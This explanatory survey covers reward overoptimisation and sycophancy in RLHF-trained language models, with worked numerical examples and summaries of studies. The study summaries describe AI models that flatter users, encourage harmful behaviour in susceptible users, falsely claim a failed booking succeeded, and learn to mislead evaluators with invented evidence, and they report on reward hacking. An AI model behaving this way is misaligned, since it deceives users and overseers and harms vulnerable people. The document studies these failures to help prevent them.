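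If reward models have light tails, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. A variation on one of their examples shows how little dependence is needed. In it, the quality of letters is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Letters within one standard deviation of the mean are scored with an error whose mean is 0 and standard deviation is 2, and all other letters get an exact score. The score is then right on average at every level of quality. Yet letters that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, while those that score above 4 average only about 0.32. Letters with a quality above 4 are so rare that nearly all the letters scoring above 4 are ordinary ones with large positive errors.

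(Even stricter selection slowly brings the average back up towards 1, though never above it. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which seems to be a slip.)

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find that the tail of the error is critical. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a similar classification without assuming that the error is independent of the goal, which is probably false for real reward models.

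### Ensembles and pessimism

If several reward models learn from the same comparisons, they should agree about familiar responses and may disagree about strange ones. A developer can use the disagreement as a warning. Suppose three reward models score two letters:

| | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − ½ × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with an odd stock phrase | 9, 5, 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
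| Plain letter | 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The first letter has the higher mean score because one model greatly overrates it. The plain letter scores higher if we take the lowest score instead, or subtract a penalty for disagreement between the models. Both methods are pessimistic because they treat an uncertain score as probably too high.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three methods with ensembles of five reward models in a smaller version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, neither pessimistic method overoptimised, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels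 and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced the decline but removed it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty weight (λ) of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered quality. With a single reward model, stopping the decline took a λ of 0.2, which left the policy noticeably worse.

The five reward models differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of their training data. Such models can easily disagree on errors caused by randomly reversed labels. A bias that raters share, such as a liking for flattery, does not make the models disagree, so neither form of pessimism would correct it. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title gives a more guarded conclusion, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

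Ensembles also take extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore proposes estimating the uncertainty of a single trained reward model. Coste and colleagues consider an ensemble's requirements modest compared with those of a larger reward model, which needs a larger language model to start from.

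### Training without a reward model

DPO learns directly from preference pairs, so it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO still overoptimises. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of λ. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

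As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. Policies with a small λ often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model's win rate fell almost immediately, while the largest model's fell little or not at all with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

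Rafailov and colleagues explain the problem using three possible responses. Suppose one rater prefers a frank letter to a gentle one, another prefers the gentle one, and nobody has judged a funny one. The reference policy is equally likely to write the frank and gentle letters. DPO's loss depends only on how much the policy has raised the probability of one of these two relative to the other, so it is lowest whenever they remain equally likely. A policy that writes each of them 1% of the time and the funny letter 98% of the time therefore has the same minimum loss as one that writes each of them half the time.

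A reward model would score the funny letter, though possibly badly, whereas DPO never scores it. As the probabilities of the judged letters fall, the total probability of all other outputs must rise. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues saw all three methods shift substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

A DPO-trained policy contains an implicit reward, λ · log(π/π_ref), whose accuracy is the share of new response pairs it ranks correctly. Within each model size, this accuracy had no visible relation to the win rate. Raychev and colleagues found much the same for separate judges.

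### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues asked when a developer could optimise a proxy without risking a lower true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, the proxy and true reward are *unhackable*, and a change in policy that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

This is much harder to satisfy than ranking every response correctly. Suppose letters A, B and C have true qualities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and a proxy scores them 1, 0.8 and 0. The order is right, but policies can also mix letters:

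| Policy | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A 70% of the time, C 30% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Always B | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the quality, so the pair is hackable.

The paper's main theorem shows that this is unavoidable if the available policies include some region in which every probability can vary slightly. Any unhackable pair of rewards must then rank all the policies identically, unless one of the rewards is constant. The proof is short when a whole response is one action. If neither reward is constant, an unhackable pair has a policy that is best by both rewards and another that is worst by both. Mixing these two in different proportions covers every level of either reward. For any third policy, one mixture matches its true reward and one matches its proxy reward. If these mixtures differ, one halfway between them beats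 the third policy by one reward and loses to it by the other, which an unhackable pair doesn't allow. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so both rewards give the same ranking.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because that set still includes such a region. Considering only a finite list of policies can help. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because the ignored room is never worth more than a room that counts. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

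The paper claimed that every finite list with at least two distinguishable policies has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies must not all lie on one line. For example, if the list contains only "always A", "always C" and a coin toss between them, every reward places the coin toss exactly halfway between the other two, so no proxy can tie just two of the three.

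Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewarding a narrow task can lead a policy to act against people's broader values. If those values are the true reward, the narrow reward is a proxy for them, and by the theorem the pair is hackable. This applies even to a perfect checker for 17 × 24, because it doesn't test whether the explanation insults the reader.

But hackability shows only that a harmful step exists, and training may never take it. In the example with three letters, a policy that keeps optimising the proxy eventually writes A every time, which is also the best policy by true quality. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It would count a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable because solving climate change scores badly on it, though no robot is likely to discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. Experiments can measure how often hackable rewards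 lead to hacking. In one that Skalse and colleagues cite, Pan and colleagues gave agents flawed rewards in nine settings and found hacking in five.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), as described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), proposes a looser definition. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and it calls such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy. In the worked best-of-n example, 1,000 draws are past the peak but still much better than one draw. The proxy would count as hackable only because, if the curve continued, more than 24 million draws would be worse than one.

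### When the gold reward is a model

Skalse and colleagues recommend that developers treat a learned reward as a way to train a policy, then validate that policy before release. Validation needs a better measure of quality than the reward, and in most of the experiments above that measure was another model.

Gao and colleagues' gold reward had the same architecture as their proxies and was only twice the size of the largest. Similar models may make similar mistakes, and any mistake they share counts as real quality in this experiment. The measured decline could be smaller than the one people would see. The riddle about holes suggests there are such mistakes. The best of 30,000 answers defined a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold reward scored it 0.55, higher than the answer "A sponge".

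Using a larger gold model, as Aouad and colleagues did, probably reduces this problem, but human labels have errors too. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they want. Their example is a simulated robot hand, trained on human comparisons, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. An experiment that treats its gold reward as the truth can't measure this kind of error.

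## Rewarding helpfulness: flattery, length and persuasion

Someone who asks a model for help with a letter to an estranged brother can quickly tell whether the draft reads well and takes their side, but not whether the brother will answer it. They may well rate a draft that blames him for the quarrel above one that admits they both behaved badly, and then never get a reply.

A rater sees only the answer and judges it at once, so an unhelpful answer can seem helpful. Raters can't detect some faults from the answer alone, such as an invented statistic they have no time to look up. Other faults have consequences only after the rating. A reward model trained on these judgements predicts how helpful an answer looks when it is rated, so optimising for its score can make answers look more helpful without making them more helpful.

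The best-studied result is sycophancy, which means endorsing what the user believes or wants to hear when it is false or unsound. Agreeing with a correct claim, such as that 17 × 24 is 408, isn't sycophantic.

### What early preference data rewarded

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants trained partly on human feedback. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user objected to an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

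The researchers tested whether human feedback was responsible by having GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from a public preference dataset using 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from these features. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful responses.

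Optimising for the reward model used to train Claude 2 made assistants repeat users' mistakes less often as n grew in best-of-n sampling, but more often during reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed to it.

Better raters might help, but only up to a point. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a common misconception with two replies, one correcting it and one arguing persuasively for it. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They had no internet access, and they didn't hold the misconception themselves. A user who does may be even harder to convince.

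### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward makes sycophancy more common. Let g be 1 if a response endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Under the exact solution from the opening section, the change in the average of g is

E[g] under π_λ − E[g] under π_ref = Cov(g, exp(r/λ)) / Z(x)

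where the covariance is over responses from the reference policy. The proof takes two steps. The trained policy's average of g is the reference policy's average of g · exp(r/λ), divided by Z(x). Subtracting the reference policy's average of g then leaves an average of a product minus a product of averages, which is a covariance.

Agreement therefore grows exactly when it correlates positively with the exponentiated reward across the reference policy's responses. Suppose 20% of its letters flatter the writer, and flattering letters score 1 while honest ones score 0. With λ at 1, the odds of a flattering letter rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e ≈ 0.68, or about 40% of letters. With λ at 1/3, the share is about 83%.

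The exponential makes rare high scores important. If one honest letter in 20 scores 3 instead of 0, flattering letters still have the higher average score, but the result changes:

| Scores of honest letters | Flattering letters at λ = 1 | At λ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 40% | 83% |
| One in 20 scores 3, the rest 0 | 26% | 1% |

At the lower λ, the policy mostly writes the excellent honest letters. If a few flattering letters have very high scores, it can instead end up writing mostly those. Average scores reliably predict the direction of the change only when optimisation is weak.

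Shapira and colleagues add that a reference policy that almost never agrees with a false claim gives training little to amplify. This protection also depends on λ. If one letter in 1,000 is flattering and has a lead of 1, training raises the flattering share to about 2% at λ = 1/3 but to 96% at λ = 0.1.

Best-of-n behaves similarly. If the reward model ranks every flattering letter above every honest one, best-of-16 picks a flattering letter about 97% of the time, as often as it picked a right answer to the sum.

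### How raters' bias enters the reward

The reward model can learn to score agreement higher only from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. When the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices exactly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins. If 60% of raters choose the flattering letter, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. With λ at 0.1, that gap raises the share of flattering letters from 20% to about 94%.

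Raters can prefer flattery more often than not and still give it a lower average score than honesty. Suppose 90% of flattering letters beat an honest one 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so gushing that they win only 1% of the time. Flattering letters then win 54% of comparisons, but their average score is about 0.1 below that of the honest ones. This lower average discourages flattery only when optimisation is weak. With λ at 0.1, the policy stops writing gushing letters but uses the subtler flattery in about 93% of its letters.

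Raters might favour agreement with the user because it seems kind or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that shared mistakes make rewards more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

They did test how often public reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions to which a user adds a wrong guess or an objection, and had models write 64 replies that supported the user and 64 that corrected them. The supportive replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and this proportion was similar for three reward models with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made a different model more sycophantic on the prompts where supportive replies had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

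The theorem predicts the direction of these changes, so the useful finding is that scores on one model's replies predicted how another model would change. The 30–40% figure is less certain because the supportive and corrective replies came from different instructions, so they may differ in length and confidence as well as in agreement. Also, one of the prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is nothing to correct.

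### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the flattery and began restoring the previous version the next day.

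The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

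Invented numbers show how a change of weights could do this. Suppose the primary reward scores flattering letters 1 point below honest ones, while user ratings score them 2 points above:

| Weights (primary reward, user ratings) | Lead of flattering letters | Share after training at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.5% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | +0.2 | 65% |

Before training, the share is again 20%. Neither reward has changed, but the combined reward now favours flattery. OpenAI hasn't published its weights or an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

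OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But that trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, comparisons and usage, so it had the same bias as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

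Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the company's Model Spec, which has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore stated its objective correctly but didn't enforce it through its rewards and tests.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what a letter writer wants, but it depends on many things besides the answer.

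### Learning which users to flatter

User ratings are free and plentiful, and they come from the people the model is supposed to help. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what could go wrong if a developer repeatedly trained on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the users' positive and negative ratings.

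In one set of conversations, a user wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rated encouragement highly. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging the user. In another set, the model tried to book a ticket and failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when they heard about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from travelling.

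Few real users would reward all of this, so Williams and colleagues also made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Even when these were 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sound advice. The exact solution suggests why the model can learn this even when susceptible users are rare. It applies to each prompt separately, so the policy can behave differently with a user if the prompt contains a clue about them. At 2%, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

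Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harm, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using LLM judges to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Because the users were simulated, this result shows what can happen, but not how often it does. The background text also hinted clearly at who was susceptible, for example by implying that a user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real conversations may contain weaker clues, though an assistant that remembers months of conversations could have many.

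### Wrong answers that convince people

Besides telling raters what they want to hear, a policy can raise its approval by making its mistakes harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave human evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program.

For the passages, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two reward models. The task-specific one had learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages, made without a time limit. The general one had learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked code.

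| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The task-specific reward model gave almost no extra protection, since the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points with either reward model. Evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers from the model trained with the task-specific one, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

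The trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. The evaluators were still careful. They spent the full three minutes on passages both before and after the model was trained, and slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

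When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness, its accuracy improved and it misled people far less. The problem therefore seems to come from the error in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The study used small models and tight time limits, and evaluators with an hour might have caught more mistakes. But many people who supply preference data also spend only about a minute on each comparison.

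### Length

A rater in a hurry may take a long answer as a sign of effort. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were wordy. They also cite a study by Singhal and others in which a model wrote long answers of lower quality after training on a reward learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

The theorem about agreement applies to any feature of a response, so a small preference for length can also have a large effect. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's letters are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. Suppose also that when one letter is 50 words longer than another, raters choose the longer one 52.5% of the time, which gives it a lead of 0.1 in reward. Multiplying a normal distribution by an exponential moves its mean by the variance times the slope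 of the exponent. The average letter therefore grows to 250 words when λ is 0.1, and to 450 when λ is 0.02, provided the reward keeps rising that far.

A longer letter may also be better because it contains more, such as an explanation along with an apology. Separating the effects of length and content requires changing one while holding the other fixed. Sharma and colleagues came close to this in their tests using common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the mistake above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, though the mistaken reply still scored higher on 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

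Both corrections were true, so much of that 95% reflected the missing explanation rather than a preference for falsehood. But an explanation adds both length and information, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects. People wrote the brief corrections and a model wrote the explained ones, which could also have affected the scores. A cleaner test would pad the brief correction with repetition and see whether its score rose.

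Developers can also balance the data so that the longer response wins only half the time, as Fein and colleagues did with their pairs of stories. This removes the average reward for length, but also some of the reward for saying more when the user needs it. Training on rubrics rather than human ratings can also lengthen answers, and it nearly tripled the length of the medical answers.

### Whether newer models still do it

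Sycophancy persists, but its extent depends heavily on the model and the test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs an average of 63.7% of the time across seven model families.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from several developers on 3,298 messages designed to invite undue agreement. They counted a reply as a failure only if it didn't challenge a claim that needed correcting. Failure rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so some developers have nearly eliminated the problem on this test.

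Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised every model's failure rate, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Models also failed more often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without a profile, the average failure rate was 34% for these users and 14% for those who seemed most open to disagreement.

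Shapira and colleagues suggest that replacing human raters with LLM judges might avoid people's biases, but a judge's instructions can introduce the same biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on each rubric, and on an opposite rubric that played down the value.

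After 1,000 steps, the failure rate averaged 39.9% with the rubrics that emphasised a value and 36.9% with their opposites. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. However, the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

### When agreement is right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that the usual account, in which raters teach models to flatter, is too simple. They measured how strongly each response endorsed the user's claims in three preference datasets. Ties were the most common result in all three:

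| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, and raters who favour agreement in those cases are rewarding accuracy. For valid factual claims, the preference was about 14 points in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues analysed.

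Results differed between the datasets for invalid claims on moral and personal matters, the category closest to a letter about a family quarrel. Chatbot Arena raters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators, who came from five countries, slightly favoured disagreement. Chatbot Arena raters judge answers to their own prompts, so the result fits the conjecture that such raters reward agreement more, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

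Even a weak average preference can do harm, because optimisation can magnify it. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and 52% in Community Alignment. If the same odds applied to flattering and honest letters, training at λ = 0.1 would raise the share of flattering letters from 20% to about 90% with the HH-RLHF odds and about 40% with the Community Alignment odds. These figures are rough, because they attribute the whole difference to agreement, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the data. They do point out that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims could learn to associate agreement with reward more generally.

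### What a penalty on agreement would cost

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/λ) over the reference policy's agreeing responses to a false claim, and m₀ the average over its correcting ones. The developer subtracts

c(x) = max{0, λ · log(m₁/m₀)}

from the reward of every response that agrees. If flattering letters score 1 and honest ones 0, the penalty is exactly 1 and their share stays at 20%. In the version with a few excellent honest letters, it is 0.33 at λ = 1 and zero at λ = 1/3, where training already reduces flattery. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference policy, this one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. The penalty only prevents growth, so a developer who finds 20% too high needs a larger one.

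Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with this penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The penalty's effect on other qualities has not yet been tested.

The formula applies only to false claims, and a developer who can't identify them may penalise all agreement instead. Suppose a user correctly says that 17 × 24 is 408. The reference policy agrees 90% of the time, and the reward for agreeing is 0.5 higher than for disagreeing. At λ = 1/3, training raises the rate of agreement to 98%. A penalty of 1 on every agreeing reply lowers the rate to 67%, so the model contradicts a correct user one time in three.

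A test for undue agreement would miss this damage. Bhattacharjee and colleagues record unjustified contradiction separately, so a model that disputed everything its users said would have a failure rate of zero on their main measure. The policy may also learn to evade whatever detects agreement, for example by leaving out an objection instead of endorsing a user's claim. The omission would mislead the user just as much and be harder to recognise.

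Many claims in personal requests can't be verified. If a user writes that their brother was cruel to miss their mother's funeral, nobody outside the family can check it. A good reply might accept that his absence hurt and still ask whether he had a reason. A detector that gives each reply a single label has to classify this one as either agreement or correction.

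## Rewarding creativity: sameness and verbal habits

A mild preference among raters can turn flattery into a habit, and it can do the same with a word, a name or a plot. The rewards described so far mostly score each response separately, so they can't encourage variety across responses.

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always writes the highest-scoring response (see the opening section). Even if two poems tie for the top score, always writing the same one earns as much reward as alternating between them.

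### How a slight preference becomes a rule

Suppose 60% of raters prefer "begin" to "start" in a certain sentence, and the reference policy uses each word half the time. As with the flattering letters, a 60% preference makes the reward for "begin" about 0.41 higher. At λ = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of "begin" by about 58, so the trained policy writes "begin" about 98% of the time.

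Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the general rule for two responses. If a share p of raters prefers response y, then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/λ)

The gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), so dividing it by λ raises those odds to the power 1/λ. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1, which means a power between 10 and 100. With an even reference policy, the favoured word then appears this often:

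| Raters who prefer it | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

At λ = 1, the policy matches the raters. But a λ this large also limits how much training can improve the policy. If 80% of raters prefer one letter to another, training multiplies the odds of the preferred letter over the other by only four.

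The difficulty is that the KL penalty does two jobs. It favours policies that spread their probability widely (those with high entropy), and it discourages text that the reference policy finds unlikely. Slocum and colleagues give the two jobs separate weights, η for entropy and λ for the reference policy, which changes the optimum to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(λ/η) · p^(1/η)

With λ at 0.1 and η at 0.2, the policy writes "begin" 88% of the time. With η at 1, the raters' preference contributes exactly its 60/40 split, but the reference policy's probabilities are raised to the power of only 0.1. Text that is a million times less likely than ordinary prose under the reference policy then starts out only four times less likely, so the policy writes some garbled sentences.

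In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, a middle setting worked best. When asked for stories about a doctor, the model trained with ordinary DPO kept using the same name. Choosing tokens more randomly varied the names but produced strings of non-words, while separate weights varied them with much less damage. Matching the raters exactly may not be desirable, because they disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the training data and some of that disagreement was probably error.

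### Whether the penalty prevents collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimal policy under the usual objective is narrow, so a better optimiser would only get closer to it. One reason is the exponential in the synonym example. The other is that when outputs have tied scores, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's proportions. If the reference policy writes one good poem 99% of the time and an equally good one 1% of the time, so will the optimal policy.

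Their remedy adds a bonus to good responses that the reference policy rarely writes. The bonus is just large enough to cancel the reference policy's preference:

bonus = λ · log(π_ref(common) / π_ref(rare))

For the two poems at λ = 0.1, this bonus is 0.1 × ln 99 ≈ 0.46, and the optimal policy then writes each poem half the time. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality on tasks with and without a checker. A developer still has to decide which poems are good enough to receive the bonus.

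*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that the optimal policy gives some probability to every response the reference policy could produce, since an exponential is never zero. But in the 80/20 case at λ = 0.1, the less popular word's share is about one in a million, which is too small for users to notice.

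Without a penalty, training may break even exact ties. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simple policy with one adjustable number for each possible outcome. As training follows the gradient of the average reward, the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

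where a is an outcome's advantage. An outcome that the policy already favours therefore gains faster than an equally good rival. Suppose a policy writes poem P 30% of the time, poem Q 20% and a bad poem 50%, and that P and Q score 1 while the bad poem scores 0. By the time the bad poem's share has fallen to 1%, P has about 82% and Q 17%. The exact solution would have kept them at three to two, or about 59% and 40%.

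After that, the drift slows because nearly every poem succeeds and the advantages approach zero. Training a real language model also changes parameters that many responses share, so the equation describes a tendency and can't predict how far a given model will narrow.

### A taste for the familiar

Mode collapse would be less of a concern if the surviving response were at least a surprising one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give a reason to expect the reverse. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias. It models the learned reward as

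r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the response's real quality, and ε(x) is noise that affects every response to the prompt equally and therefore cancels. The middle term measures familiarity by how likely a model finds the text before any human feedback. Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/λ), with γ = 1 + α/λ

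If α is positive, γ is above 1 and the policy becomes more predictable than the reference policy, even among equally good responses. Suppose three coffee jokes are equally funny and the reference policy tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α at 0.1 and λ at 0.05, γ is 3, and the new policy tells them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all responding to a request for a coffee joke with the same pun about a coffee that got "mugged".

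To test for the bias, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings, where both responses had the same correctness score. Raters still found the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when one base model measured typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 when another did.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more typical and more helpful, so part of the estimate could reflect the raters' sound judgement.

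The effect is also easy to overstate. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the test used log-probability per token. With α at 0.57 and λ at 0.1, the formula gives an exponent γ of 6.7, but if "per token" means an average over tokens, the exponent for a 200-token letter is only about 1.03. A familiar letter whose tokens average 0.5 higher in log-probability would still get about 0.29 more reward, which multiplies its odds by 17.

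### Where the variety goes

Much of this loss can happen before reward training starts, so rewards and the people who supply them may not be its only cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage. The models were trained first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then with DPO on preference pairs, and finally with RLVR without a KL penalty. Of the two versions, Think reasons before it answers and Instruct answers directly.

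The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. They did this with embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the original model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
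| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| RLVR | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

Models that went straight from the original to RLVR kept 93% of their variety. Karouzos and colleagues link the large early loss in Think to its examples, which came from only two other models. One of those, DeepSeek-R1, had already been through reward training, so its rewards may have indirectly caused some of the narrowing. Instruct's fine-tuning used examples from more sources and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. But it started from the already narrowed Think model, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment.

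On story prompts, the original model's 16 responses amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for the finished models. The finished models' wording was more varied, however, so counting distinct words or phrases would have suggested that variety had increased. An LLM judge preferred the finished models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. The models trained with only RLVR kept almost all the variety in their stories, but the judge rated those stories no better than the original's. Their training included no reward for creative writing, so these results are only weak evidence of what such a reward would do.

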